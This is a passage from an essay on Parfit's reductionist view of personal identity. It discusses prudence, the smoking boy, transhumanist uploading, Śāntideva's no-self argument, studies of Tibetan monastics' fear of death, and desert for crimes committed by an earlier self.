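A defender of the Self-interest Theory can grant that connectedness matters but say that in ordinary lives it never falls far enough to justify caring less. Parfit first answered with a general principle that it is not irrational to think an important relation matters less when it holds to a lesser degree. The moral philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that this assumes the point in dispute, like taking white marbles out of a jar and insisting that the last one must be white because all the marbles are. Parfit accepted the objection and relied on examples instead. People reasonably think that friendship, debt and kinship matter less when they are weaker. He also thought nobody could defensibly deny that he may care less about a day of pain in forty years than about a day of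 pain tomorrow. But the examples help him only if concern for oneself is like friendship, and someone who believes in equal concern will say that it isn't.

The defender can also say that all the parts of the boy's future are equally his. Parfit agreed but thought this too trivial to matter. Since all animals share ancestors, the birds outside Parfit's window are literally his relatives, in one sense as much as his children are, yet they couldn't claim an equal share of his estate. The claim about the boy would carry more weight if a soul passed unchanged through every year of his life. So the metaphysics affects what someone has reason to value here, because the same true claim supports equal concern on one view of persons and not on the other.

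### Why Parfit thought the boy was doing wrong

In his review of Parfit's book, Bernard Williams joked that irresponsible readers who hoped it would set them free would be disappointed to find that imprudence was still bad, but now because it was immoral. Parfit thought moral theories had mostly ignored great imprudence because people already condemned it as irrational. He wanted people to condemn it as immoral once they could no longer always call it irrational.

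He saw two ways to do this. One is to say that everyone ought to reduce suffering, whoever suffers. Connectedness affects how much the boy cares about the harm at sixty-five, but considered impartially the harm is still 100, so smoking for a pleasure worth 40 makes the world worse. The other is to say that people have special obligations to their future selves, as parents have to children and doctors to patients. Parfit wrote that future selves, like future generations, can't vote or defend themselves against what people do now.

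Most people think that someone has a right to be foolish if he harms only himself, but that nobody has a right to inflict serious harm on others for no good reason. If the boy's smoking is more like harming someone else, there is a stronger case for stopping him by force. Parfit accepted this, though he added that people do better to learn from their own mistakes, and that outsiders often can't tell what is a mistake.

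Treating future selves like other people is awkward in cases other than smoking. It's normally wrong to impose burdens on other people without their consent, but people burden their later selves all the time. A woman of twenty-five takes out a thirty-year mortgage, or has a child, and can't ask herself at fifty for permission. Parfit could say that these choices also benefit the older woman, and that he condemned only great harm done for no good reason. That reply works for the mortgage, but it is less convincing for a climber who loses his toes at twenty-five to reach a summit he no longer cares about at sixty. Most people wouldn't say that he wronged anyone, although he would certainly have wronged a companion whose toes he sacrificed for the same purpose.

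### Acting as one agent

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who works on Kant, objected that Parfit did not take proper account of the fact that persons are agents, as Sauchelli summarises her view in *Introduction to the Collection*. She starts from the fact that a person has one body to act with. If half of a man's desires tell him to leave a party and the other half tell him to stay, he can't do both. He has to choose as a single decision-maker, whatever the metaphysics of his mind. The same is true over time, because most actions take time. Nobody can train as a doctor without relying on a later self to sit the exams. So a person identifies with his future self because he has to in order to act, not because he has discovered a fact that makes them one.

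This explains well why reductionists go on making plans, but it does much less to show that the boy should give up smoking. He has no plans that reach to sixty-five, so nothing he is doing now requires him to identify with the man he will be then. People can also rely on someone without caring about them. A relay runner relies completely on the next runner to finish the race but may not care what happens to her afterwards.

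Reductionists can also accept Korsgaard's point about agency. Sauchelli describes Carol Rovane's reply that a person's existence consists only in intentional activities related in the right way. On Rovane's view, Korsgaard has shown which connections reductionists should count, but has not given them a reason to believe in a further fact.

### A whole life

Susan Wolf, an American moral philosopher, said that Parfit had convinced her of reductionism and that her interest in persons had not lessened "a bit". In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) contrasts this with Parfit's report that he came to care less about his own life. Parfit and Wolf could each say that the other hadn't thought hard enough about what reductionism implies, and Adams saw no way for either to win the argument that way.

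Wolf's main objection concerns children. A small child has very little connectedness with the adult she will become. If people's concern for those they love faded with connectedness, parents would have little motive to make a four-year-old do anything she disliked for that adult's sake. Suppose years of music lessons would give the child 20 units of misery and the adult 50 units of pleasure. At a connectedness of 0.2, the adult's pleasure would count for only 10, so the parents should cancel the lessons. Parents don't reason like this, and most people would be appalled if they did.

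Wolf added that the reason to care about persons is that they can live interesting, admirable and rewarding lives, which a person's experiences on one afternoon can't do. She thought life is better when people care about persons in this way. Parfit replied that good effects can't make a desire rational, and at most give people a reason to have or keep it. For example, he thought it would be irrational not to care what happens to oneself on future Tuesdays, whatever good came of not caring.

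Adams tried to answer this by looking at what concern for a whole life makes possible. His parents had treated his whole life as a project, and he had learned to do the same. This let him marry, apply for a thirty-year mortgage, and start scholarly work that would take twenty years. These commitments would make little sense if he cared less about himself as the connections faded. He could even hope to change in ways he couldn't foresee, knowing he would lose some connectedness. So he thought it reasonable to keep his concern for his future constant through the ordinary changes of a lifetime, though a radical enough loss of connectedness might put some future outside the project.

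Adams didn't claim that everyone must live like this. He accepted that caring less about a distant and less connected future isn't necessarily irrational, and wrote that if his parents had neglected him, he might have lived for the moment and never learned to postpone gratification. The smoking boy may be such a person, and Adams gives him no reason to change. But Adams does show that people who care about their whole lives don't need a further fact to justify that concern, since they can point to the marriages and the books.

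Adams also mentions the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who thought that being the same self over time, in the way that matters, takes a constantly renewed commitment. Like Parfit, Kierkegaard thought this kind of selfhood depends on psychological connections. This made him care about it more, because he saw it as something people have to achieve.

### What ordinary concern rests on

Mark Johnston argued that ordinary concern for oneself never rested on belief in a further fact. If he is right, reductionism undermines a philosopher's theory about why people care about themselves, but not their actual reasons. People cared about being there tomorrow, and if being there tomorrow turns out to consist in continuity, they should care about continuity. He accepted that identity isn't what matters in cases such as division, but thought this showed only that people can reasonably extend their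 self-concern to someone else in a bizarre situation, not that they are wrong about ordinary life.

Ernest Sosa supports this kind of reply with the example of a man who loves cubes but is indifferent to six-sided solids with square faces. When he learns that cubes are such solids, he should start loving those solids rather than stop loving cubes. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, answers that someone who prizes amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably stop prizing it when he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz.

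Both examples are convincing because the reason for the attachment is stipulated. The man who loves cubes loves them for what they are, and the owner of the amethyst valued it for a power it doesn't have. Weir assumes that people who want to be alive next year are like the owner of the amethyst, and Johnston assumes that they aren't. Evidence for either assumption has to come from what happens to people's concern for themselves when their beliefs about themselves change.

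### Experiments on patience

Psychologists have studied this by looking at beliefs about how much a person will change, rather than beliefs about the further fact. In the five studies of *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) tested whether people who expect to be less connected with their future selves are less willing to wait for a larger reward.

In one study, 141 university students read about identity a week or two before graduation. Some read that graduation radically changes a person's core identity, and others read that identity is fixed by the end of adolescence. The students then chose between a $120 gift card in a week and a larger one in a year, knowing that one student would receive the card they chose. On average, those who had read that graduation changes identity wanted $67 extra to wait, and those who had read that identity is fixed wanted $51.

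The students who expected to change might have been unsure what they would want in a year. To test this, Bartels and Urminsky gave 118 young adults similar passages and varied whether winners could wait to choose the shop. People were more patient when they could choose later, so uncertainty about their tastes did matter. But expecting to change reduced patience by a similar amount whether or not they could wait to choose.

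Another method avoided telling people whether they would change. The researchers asked 97 undergraduates how easily they could think of reasons why their identity would stay stable over the next year, with half asked about two reasons and half about ten. Finding ten seems hard, so that group felt less stable and rated their connectedness at 4.29 on a six-point scale, against 4.71 for the others. They also said they would buy a laptop 1.8 months sooner, on average, than the other group, although its price was falling by $250 every three months. They treated $100 in a year as worth about $48 now, while the other group treated it as worth about $65.

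An online study of 71 adults, using the same method, found a difference over a year (about $54 versus $66) but no significant difference over a month. This fits Parfit's prediction that discounting by connectedness seldom affects the near future.

All these studies changed people's expectations just before asking them to choose, which might have given them the idea that the expectations and the choice were linked. So Bartels and Urminsky also asked 94 students how connected they felt with their future selves, contacted them again three weeks later, and offered the 57 who replied a choice of gift cards. Students who had felt more connected were more patient, with a correlation of 0.29, so connectedness accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in patience.

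The effects are modest, and most of the main results, from samples of 57 to 141 people, only just reached statistical significance. Effects like these often turn out smaller when studies are repeated with more people. In an earlier study, from 2002, the psychologist Shane Frederick found no correlation between people's connectedness and their patience.

In 2009, the psychologist Hal Hershfield and two colleagues reported from brain scans that people whose brain activity was most alike when they thought about their present and future selves devalued later rewards less. They also found that people with more savings and property rated themselves as more similar to who they would be in ten years. Feeling similar may lead people to save, but the money could just as well explain the feeling, since people with a house and a secure job have good reason to expect to be much the same in ten years.

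The results suggest that many people already care less about their future selves when they expect to be less connected to them, even if they have never read Parfit. Participants did not have to become reductionists for this to happen, since a student who believes in souls can also expect graduation to change her, and a reductionist can expect to stay the same. This supports Johnston a little, because it means that at least part of ordinary self-concern depends on connections and not on a further fact. It counts against Adams's view as a description of how people live, since his concern for his future was meant to stay constant through changes much like graduation. But Adams was saying what is reasonable, and people who care less after reading one paragraph about graduation may just be easily swayed.

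### Experiments on giving

Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013), in *Selfless giving*, tested whether people who expect to change are more generous, as Parfit's account of himself would suggest. They gave 125 adults a one-in-four chance of winning $6 and asked how much they would donate to the charity Save the Children. Half would receive their winnings in a week and half in a year. Among those waiting a year, people who felt less connected with their future selves gave more, with a correlation of 0.26, but connectedness made no difference among those waiting a week.

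In a second study, with 155 people, the researchers changed how connected people felt to their future selves by asking for two or ten reasons why their identity would stay the same, then having them read a passage about whether people change. The result was the same but clearer. Those who expected to change gave significantly more of next year's money, but no more of next week's. In another study, participants hypothetically split $155 between their future selves and someone from a list they had made of people they knew, according to *Feeling generous?*, a summary from Bartels's business school, Chicago Booth. When they felt closer to that person than to their future selves, they gave the person between $10 and $20 more than they kept.

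So expecting to change can make people both more impatient and more generous, which Scientific American's *When Neglecting One’s Future Benefits Others* describes as a paradox. Discounting explains most of the paradox. Suppose a woman values a dollar for herself now at 1 and a dollar for a starving child at 0.5, whenever it arrives. If she values a dollar for herself next year at 0.9, she will keep next year's money. If she values it at 0.3, she will give it to the child, and she will also prefer a smaller gift card now to a much larger one next year. Giving the money away and taking the smaller card both leave her future self with less, to benefit either the child or her present self.

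On this explanation, she cares no more about the child than before. The results for money due in a week support this, because if feeling disconnected made people care more about others for their own sake, they should have given more of that money too. The experiments therefore show a side effect of caring less about oneself. They don't reproduce the change Parfit described, in which other people came to seem closer.

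Other evidence also suggests that a weaker sense of self doesn't simply make people kinder. Bartels and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Hershfield and others in which people who felt *more* connected with their future selves behaved less unethically towards others. Tibetan monastics who deny the self have been strikingly unwilling to give. Someone who doesn't care about next year also has less reason to worry about being caught, or about what people will think of them by then. The extra generosity may appear only in simple choices, such as how to divide money that hasn't arrived yet.

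### Wanting to become posthuman

Transhumanists want to use technology to escape ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. Some expect to replace the brain bit by bit with silicon circuits, or to upload themselves by copying their minds onto a computer. They call the resulting beings posthumans, meaning beings so enhanced that they no longer clearly count as human. Weir supposes for the sake of argument that all this will work and that the posthumans will be conscious. He asks whether any of them would be you, and argues that transhumanists rely on two incompatible views of persons.

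Advocates of becoming posthuman appeal to self-interest, saying that you will avoid death and enjoy unimaginable happiness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", which describes the joys of posthuman life, is signed "Your Possible Future Self". But when they explain how you could survive the change, they turn to reductionism. The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes himself as principally a pattern that persists through time, and a computer could preserve a pattern. According to Weir, the promise to *you* is as exciting as it sounds only if there is a further fact about identity, but the assurance that you will survive depends on there being no such fact.

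A transhumanist who remains a reductionist has to explain why survival is worth wanting. Weir thinks Johnston's defence of the importance of identity can't help, because it sets aside bizarre cases, and uploading is one. Someone who could have her mind copied onto two computers instead of one would face Parfit's problem of division in practice.

Weir overstates his argument when he says that, for a reductionist, your future existence should have no value to you. That is close to the Extreme Claim, and Parfit thought the Moderate Claim equally defensible. Weir does allow that a reductionist can place some value on having connected successors. He argues that this value will be small and will shrink as the connections weaken, so reductionists should prefer modest enhancements that leave most of a person's character as it was. But the value could still be large after being reduced for weak connectedness.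 If a posthuman life were worth a hundred ordinary lives and your connectedness with it were only 0.05, it would still count as much as five ordinary lives. Weir needs to claim that below some level of connectedness the posthuman's happiness is no more your concern than a stranger's. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that connections weaken.

Psychological continuity could help transhumanists more than direct psychological connections could. If a woman changes slowly over centuries, an unbroken chain of strong connections will link her to the posthuman at the end, even if the posthuman remembers nothing of her. A transhumanist who relies on this chain has to accept that the boy who smokes has the same reason to care about the old man.

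If transhumanists believe in a further fact instead, they can easily explain why survival matters, but they have to show that the person who wakes up in the computer will be you. The philosopher of mind David Chalmers offers an argument that doesn't depend on reductionism. Suppose a circuit replaces one per cent of your brain and does the same job. He says you would survive, because otherwise the everyday death of brain cells might be killing you without your knowing. Replacing each further one per cent is the same kind of step, so you would survive them all. Weir replies that he could probably survive having one per cent of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, but that it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made of Lego. Unlike the brick, the circuits do the work of the cells they replace, but anyone who says this is enough to preserve a person assumes what Chalmers needed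 to prove.

Chalmers also argues the other side. A digital copy made while you are still alive would not be you, and it is hard to see how destroying you afterwards could turn it into you. Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligent computer will work out which procedures people survive. Weir thinks computing power won't help, because someone who believes in a further fact needs new information about where souls go, which physical and psychological facts don't supply. Religious believers have the same problem with life after death, but they can trust God to get them there.

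Transhumanists could also stop promising survival. Bostrom has written that preserving personal identity "is not everything", and that people might be satisfied if some parts of themselves lived on and flourished. Weir sees no appeal in leaving behind digital copies of himself if none of them is him, and says he would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles.

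## Tibetan monks and nuns who deny the self and fear its end

Derek Parfit reached his view of persons through arguments and had to review those arguments to keep believing it. Tibetan monks and nuns learn a similar view as part of their religion, which also teaches that people who understand it will fear death less and care more about others. If beliefs about the self shape those attitudes, the effect should be easy to find among them.

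### The no-self doctrine

Lindahl and Britton (2019) report in *I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here* that Buddhists of all lineages think the self is in some sense an illusion, and that this illusion keeps people suffering. Practitioners and scholars still debate in what sense it is an illusion. Buddhists call the doctrine *anattā* in Pāli and *anātman* in Sanskrit, and English translators call it "no-self", "non-self" or "not-self".

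*Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (Garfield, Nichols and colleagues, 2015) describes how the doctrine that there is no self should affect people in the Mahāyāna tradition, which includes Tibetan Buddhism. On this account, people suffer because they cling to some things and recoil from others, and they do this because they are confused about what the world is like. Part of this confusion is *self-grasping*, the habit of treating oneself and one's own things as specially important. Someone who sees that there is no self to protect should stop grasping. Mahāyāna philosophers therefore regard a false belief about the self as a moral failing rather than a harmless mistake.

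The monks and nuns accept that a monk exists in the everyday sense in which he eats breakfast and answers to his name. They say that he exists *conventionally*, as an army does. People find it useful to call many soldiers, horses and elephants an army, but the army is nothing more than the soldiers and animals. This view is close to reductionism, although some Buddhists put it more strongly than Parfit did and say that persons are unreal.

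### Śāntideva's argument

Śāntideva was an Indian monk who probably lived between the late seventh and mid-eighth centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his long poem, the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, became immensely popular in Tibet. It teaches the reader to become a *bodhisattva*, someone committed to acting for the welfare of all beings. In three verses of the eighth chapter he seems to argue from no-self to altruism:

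1. A person is a series of mental states and a collection of body parts. Series and collections are unreal, like a rosary or an army.
2. So nobody exists who could own any suffering.
3. If suffering has no owner, no suffering is special because it is mine.
4. Suffering should be prevented simply because it is suffering.
5. So anyone who has a reason to prevent some of it has the same reason to prevent all of it.

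Tibetan commentators anticipated an objection most people would make, that a woman's old age belongs to the same series as her present life, while a stranger's old age doesn't. In the Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.101*, a collection of translations and commentaries, they answer that "series" is only a label, like calling many ants a line. A nineteenth-century commentator, Minyak Kunzang Sönam, adds that people think they are crossing the river that carried off their clothes last year, although the water is different. He also points out that a hand pulls a thorn out of a foot without feeling the foot's pain.

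The hand is a weak example because the hand and the foot belong to one person, who wants the thorn out. The river is a better example because it raises the question of what the ordinary label "same" gives anyone a reason to do. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher who defended equal concern for all parts of one's life, raised the same problem in a passage that the website Vaccha quotes. He asked why, if the self is only a series of feelings, one part of the series should care more about another part of it than about any other series.

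### Caring about all pain or none

Śāntideva wants his readers to shift their concern from their own pain to pain in general. But they could accept that there is no self and stop caring about pain altogether. Kunzang Palden, whose commentary appears in the Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.103*, raises this objection by asking why anyone should remove pain if there is no self to feel it and it therefore harms no one.

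Śāntideva replies that everyone agrees suffering should be prevented. If any suffering should be prevented, all of it should, and if none should be, the reader shouldn't prevent his own either. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, objects that people may agree only because they believe that they and those they love will still exist tomorrow, so they might stop agreeing if they stopped believing in the self. Harris also objects that Śāntideva leaves a choice between preventing all suffering and preventing none, without ruling out the second.

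Parfit's Moderate Claim is an obvious repair. It holds that a person's close ties to his own future give him a reason to care about it. But his ties to a stranger's future are much weaker, so he would also have a reason to put himself first. Harris calls the problem "Śāntideva's dilemma": if the conventional person matters, selfishness can still be reasonable without a self, and if he doesn't, apathy is as reasonable as kindness.

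Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, thinks that Śāntideva's argument works only if even the conventional person doesn't exist. That would ruin the poem's purpose, because there would be no bodhisattva to help anyone. Harris finds this reading uncharitable, since the poem constantly addresses ordinary people. He prefers Barbara Clayton's comparison with arguments against discrimination. On her reading, a man who favours his own future has to point to a relevant difference between it and other people's, and a conventional label isn't one. This makes the argument more plausible, but it still doesn't rule out apathy, because he could treat everyone equally by caring about no one's future, just as a restaurant that refuses to serve some customers could stop discriminating by closing.

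Mark Siderits defended Śāntideva against Williams in *The Reality of Altruism* (2000), but Harris argues that his version doesn't escape the dilemma either.

The argument needs a separate premise that suffering is bad whoever has it. Garfield and colleagues say that care in this tradition rests on that insight, which is hard to deny when in pain. But a Christian who believes in souls can also accept it and conclude, without giving up the self, that she should help strangers. No-self then only removes one excuse for favouring oneself. Schmidthausen raises a similar doubt about motivation. He argues that seeing that things are not the self explains why someone would let go of them, but not where an impulse to help others would come from. Perhaps the impulse appears only in people who already had it.

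Śāntideva may have meant the verses as a meditation technique rather than a proof. Harris makes this point in *Altruism in the Charnel Ground* and notes that the rest of the chapter consists of meditations. Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, describe three reasonable ways to read the verses. If the verses are a technique, the useful question is whether people who practise it become less selfish.

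### What the monastics believe

In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested the effects of the doctrine by comparing people who grew up with different religions. They surveyed Tibetan monks and nuns at Byalkuppe and Mundgod in India, lay Tibetans in northern India, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus around Varanasi, and Americans recruited online. They also asked 30 senior Tibetan monastic scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist should. The number of participants ranged from about 520 for the questions about the self to nearly 1,600 for those about death.

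| Group | Connectedness with future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Use no-self to cope with death | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always keep the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
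| American Christians | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |
| Scholars' ideal answer | no figure | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | no figure |

For the first column, participants rated how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The question listed personality, likes and dislikes, beliefs, values and life goals. The monastics averaged 6.1, and all 60 answered 0 for five years ahead.

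That zero is hard to take as a forecast. A monk who expected to be completely different in five years would expect to lose his Buddhist beliefs and his commitment to monastic life. A monk who answered zero was more likely giving the answer he had learned. The monastics' scores on the core-self questions were also statistically indistinguishable from the scholars' ideal. So the answers show that the monastics know and affirm the doctrine, but not how far it has changed what they expect to happen to them.

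Other evidence suggests that the monastics' training did more than teach them what to say. Garfield and colleagues told participants about scientists who gave a horse all the typical features of a deer, and about others who turned a tie into shoelaces. Christians, Hindus and lay Tibetans were much more likely to say that the horse was still a horse than that the tie was still a tie, which suggests that they thought animals have a hidden essence. The monastics distinguished much less between the two. The question wasn't about the self, so they couldn't simply repeat an official answer.

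The coping question is less informative. Participants ticked any thoughts that reassured them about death, and one option was that no self stays the same over time. Two-thirds of the Hindus ticked it, although as a group they strongly agreed that people have an unchanging core. Some participants may have ticked anything that sounded comforting, so the fact that 95% of the monastics ticked this option doesn't show that the thought reassures them.

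### What the monastics fear

The researchers expected the monastics to fear death less than the other groups did. Their questionnaire had 31 statements about dying in a year's time, covering worries such as the effect on family and punishment in the afterlife. Four concerned self-annihilation, including one about "the loss and destruction of the self". The monastics averaged 5.74 out of 7 on those four, and no other group scored above 3.63.

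The paper's abstract states that the monastics "showed significantly greater fear of death than any other group", which is broader than the result. On the whole questionnaire, the monastics' scores were indistinguishable from most other groups', and Nichols and colleagues write in the body of the paper that the monastics did not fear death more overall. In their 2015 article, the team reported that the groups didn't differ at all once they left out the self-annihilation statements. These are only four of the 31 statements, so scoring about 2.4 points higher on them raises the overall average by only about 0.3. Even so, Lion's Roar's *Study Suggests Tibetan Buddhist Monastics Have an Above-average Fear of Death* told its Buddhist readers that the monastics "scored higher overall".

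The narrower finding is still surprising. A Buddhist who misses his family can't expect much help from the doctrine of no-self, just as Parfit's consolation offered little to a widow. But believing that there is no self to lose ought to remove the fear of self-annihilation.

The monastics agreed with their scholars on the questions about the self, but their answers about fear were further from the scholars' 2.23 than any other group's. Someone trying to look like a good Buddhist would have claimed not to be afraid, so the monastics' reports of fear are harder to dismiss as recited doctrine than their reports of belief.

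The monastics might have misread the fear questionnaire, on which 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 meant "totally incorrect". On the core-self questions, 7 meant strong agreement. The researchers reversed the fear scores so that a high number would mean more fear. If the monastics read the scale backwards, their true score would be 8 minus 5.74, or 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. Nothing in the paper suggests this, and the lay Tibetans' answers on the same scale look ordinary, but a repeat of the study could easily rule it out by reversing the scale on half the forms.

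### The dose of medicine

Nichols and colleagues measured generosity with a separate question. Participants imagined having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take a dose of medicine and live six months longer, or let it go to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, with the stranger's gain rising from a month or less to more than five years.

Most monastics (72.1%) kept the dose every time, even when the stranger would have lived more than five years longer. Between a quarter and about a third of the Hindus and Americans did the same. Since most monastics gave the most selfish answer available, the question can't show how many more years a stranger would have to gain before they would give up the dose.

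Nichols and colleagues suggest two more flattering explanations. The monastics may have been more honest than the other three groups, though there is no good reason to suspect all three of lying. Or they may think that a monk's life does more good than a random stranger's. The instructions described the stranger as "very much like you", which is slight evidence against the second explanation, though a monk might still have pictured a layman. The researchers propose asking again about a Buddhist stranger.

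The medicine question was also hypothetical, whereas participants in the charity experiments had a chance of winning real dollars. The researchers didn't ask lay Tibetans or Bhutanese the medicine question, so they can't say whether monastic training made the monastics less generous or whether other Tibetans would have answered the same way.

Śāntideva held that people who fear their own annihilation are more selfish. Garfield and colleagues saw some support for this in the result, because the most frightened group was also the least generous. But the comparison is between a handful of groups, and the monastics differ from the others in many ways. A better test would check whether the more frightened monastics were more likely to keep the medicine.

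### Why the belief might not reach the fear

Nichols and colleagues think that the monastics sincerely deny the self but still feel that they have one. When people remember their first kiss, they feel that they were there, however much they have changed since. When they look forward to next week, they likewise feel that they will be there. Monastics also remember the past and look forward to the future, so they keep the sense of being one person from birth to death despite their training.

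The researchers support this with Tibetan autobiographies, mostly by revered teachers. In the most famous, *The Life of Milarepa*, the narrator recalls returning home, finding his mother's bones in a heap of rags, and being so overcome with grief that he could not think or speak. He sounds as though he is describing his own past rather than that of an earlier and different person.

This alone would explain why the monastics are no less afraid than other people, but not why they are more afraid. The researchers suggest that the doctrine does destroy a different belief, that the same self passes from one life to the next. Hindus and Christians expect their souls to survive. The monastics believed in life after death as strongly as the other religious groups did, but a monk can believe in rebirth without believing that *he* will be reborn, in which case death ends the only self he still feels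 he has.

The nonreligious Americans are a problem for this explanation. They also feel that they are one person throughout life, and many of them presumably expect that person to end at death. Yet they scored 3.33 on fear of self-annihilation, close to the Christians. Some of them may expect to survive death, since the group included people who called themselves spiritual but not religious. Even so, the monastics must have some further reason to be afraid. Perhaps it is that they study the end of the self constantly, while an American atheist can go months without thinking about it.

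Tibetan philosophers have their own account of why believing there is no self might not remove the fear of death. Tsongkhapa, whose work is central to Tibetan monastic education, distinguished two kinds of self-grasping. *Philosophical self-grasping* comes from bad arguments or religious teaching, and good arguments can remove it. *Innate self-grasping* is a habit that doesn't depend on any theory, and only years of meditation can remove it. On this view, the monastics had lost only the first kind, and their fear came from the second. Garfield and colleagues concluded that, for someone who wants to be less selfish and less afraid, "a little Buddhism may be worse than none at all".

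This distinction matches Parfit's experience of believing his view intellectually and still having to fight his dread. But it can also explain almost any result, because monks who are afraid can be said to still have innate self-grasping, and monks who aren't to have lost it. To test it, researchers would have to check whether people who have meditated more are less afraid.

*Death and the Self* can't show whether long-term meditation reduces the fear of self-annihilation, because none of its participants were long-term meditators. The monastics did meditate every day, as Jarrett (2018) notes in *Is death still frightening if you believe the self is an illusion?* Older Hindus and Americans feared self-annihilation less than younger ones, but the researchers found no such trend among the monastics. That is a small reason to doubt that more years in a monastery would reduce the fear, though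 an older monk hasn't necessarily meditated more.

The study also can't show that the doctrine caused the fear, because people who are unusually troubled by death may be more likely to join a monastery or stay in one. The researchers sampled only one Buddhist tradition, and they note that others differ in doctrine and practice.

### Experienced meditators

No one seems to have directly replicated *Death and the Self*. Later studies of meditators have mostly used different methods and participants, and their results are more encouraging for Buddhists.

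One group of researchers looks for signs that the brain avoids linking death with oneself. They record the magnetic fields that brain activity produces while people look at faces paired with words. The brain usually shows a characteristic response about a quarter of a second after something unexpected appears in a sequence of images. *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* describes the original finding. The response appeared when people saw a stranger's face with a death-related word, or their own face with a merely unpleasant word, but not when they saw their own face with a death-related word. The researchers interpret this as the brain treating death as something that happens to other people.

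*Training the embodied self in its impermanence* describes the same test on 38 meditators from an earlier project on losing the sense of self. The researchers had publicly registered their prediction that meditation would be associated with less of this defensiveness, and the paper's subtitle reports "neurophysiological markers of death acceptance". But 50 long-term users of ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, showed the markers of denial.

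This fits Tsongkhapa's view that training can affect something that argument doesn't. But a brain response in the first third of a second is very different from lying awake at night dreading death, and people who meditate for years may have been calmer about death before they started.

Randomised experiments avoid that last problem. *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled trial of brief mindfulness exercises. *Embracing change*, a later study of ayahuasca users, cites the trial as evidence that such training lowers people's reported fear of death. Such brief exercises can hardly have removed a habit that Tsongkhapa thought would take years of meditation to shift. Mindfulness may calm people about death, as it may calm them about other things, without changing their sense of self.

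Experienced meditators don't all take comfort in no-self, either. Mattiussi and Tressoldi interviewed 45 of them for *Advanced Meditators’ Meaning, Sense, and Emotions Related to the End of Life* (2026). The largest group, 40%, believed that consciousness continues after the body dies. Many of them inferred this from experiencing awareness as lasting and nonphysical during meditation. Another 28.9% saw death as a natural process to accept without fear or attachment, which is closer to what the Tibetan scholars thought a good Buddhist should say.

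## Crimes and promises of an earlier self

Courts punish people for what they did years ago, and people expect each other to keep old promises. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that nobody could justify either practice without a further fact about personal identity. He held that people call a ship the same ship for convenience, even after carpenters have replaced all its planks, but that a person's identity does not come in degrees and is the foundation of all rights, obligations and accountability. Reductionists think that people persist much as ships do, so they have to explain how far people are still guilty of old crimes and bound by old promises.

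### The Nobel laureate

Parfit imagines a ninety-year-old man who deservedly won the Nobel Peace Prize and now confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. The crime was serious, but Parfit thought the man might no longer deserve punishment.

Parfit treats the old man as a sane accomplice of the young one. This differs from a plea of diminished responsibility, which would say that the young man was ill or not in control of himself. A man who kept watch during a burglary deserves less punishment than the man who planned it, because he was less involved. Parfit thought that what someone deserves now likewise depends on how closely he is connected with himself at the time of the crime. Parfit gave no figures, but if the assault deserved two years in prison and the laureate's connectedness with his younger self were 0.1, he would now deserve about ten weeks. At a low enough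 level, he might deserve nothing.

Parfit agreed that the brawl was just as much the man's crime, but thought this trivial for a reductionist. Everyone who helps with a burglary is equally an accomplice, but some are far more involved than others.

The example may persuade for the wrong reason, since people may want to spare the laureate because he became a peacemaker and not because he changed. Suppose a gentle student hits a policeman one night in his youth and is a cruel old man by ninety. He is as weakly connected with his younger self as the laureate is, but few people would let him off on the grounds that he had become cruel. Parfit's view implies that the two men deserve equally little punishment for their brawls.

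It reduces credit as well as blame. If the laureate did his great work at forty, he deserves less praise for it at ninety.

### Without a further fact

Some philosophers go further and apply the Extreme Claim to desert. They hold that only the further fact could make someone deserve anything for the past, so if reductionism is true, nobody does. Parfit used the operation that divides one man into two to explain why a person might think this. Suppose a further fact makes the man on the right the original patient. The man on the left has the patient's character and seems to remember the patient's crimes, but he didn't commit them. If the patient was a homicidal maniac, the state could lock up the man on the left to protect other people, but he wouldn't deserve it. A reductionist who accepts this reasoning can conclude that everyone is related to their own past only as the man on the left is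 related to the patient's.

On this view the laureate deserves neither punishment nor his prize, and a man who hit a policeman last night deserves no punishment either. The philosopher Geoffrey Madell argued that shame, remorse, pride and gratitude also make no sense if persons are only psychologically continuous. Some people would take this as proof that reductionism is false. Parfit replied that a truth can be disturbing, and that wanting a benevolent God to exist does not refute atheism.

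But he said that a reductionist could reasonably accept or reject the claim about desert. He compared it with the dispute over whether desert is compatible with determinism, which many philosophers regard as unresolved.

Some reasons for imprisoning people would remain even if nobody deserved punishment. Whether a convict is dangerous or needs reforming depends on what he is like now. Deterrence depends on whether people considering a crime care about the older selves who might be caught. If a young burglar cares as little about himself at sixty as the smoking boy does, the prospect of arrest at sixty won't deter him.

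### Owning an act

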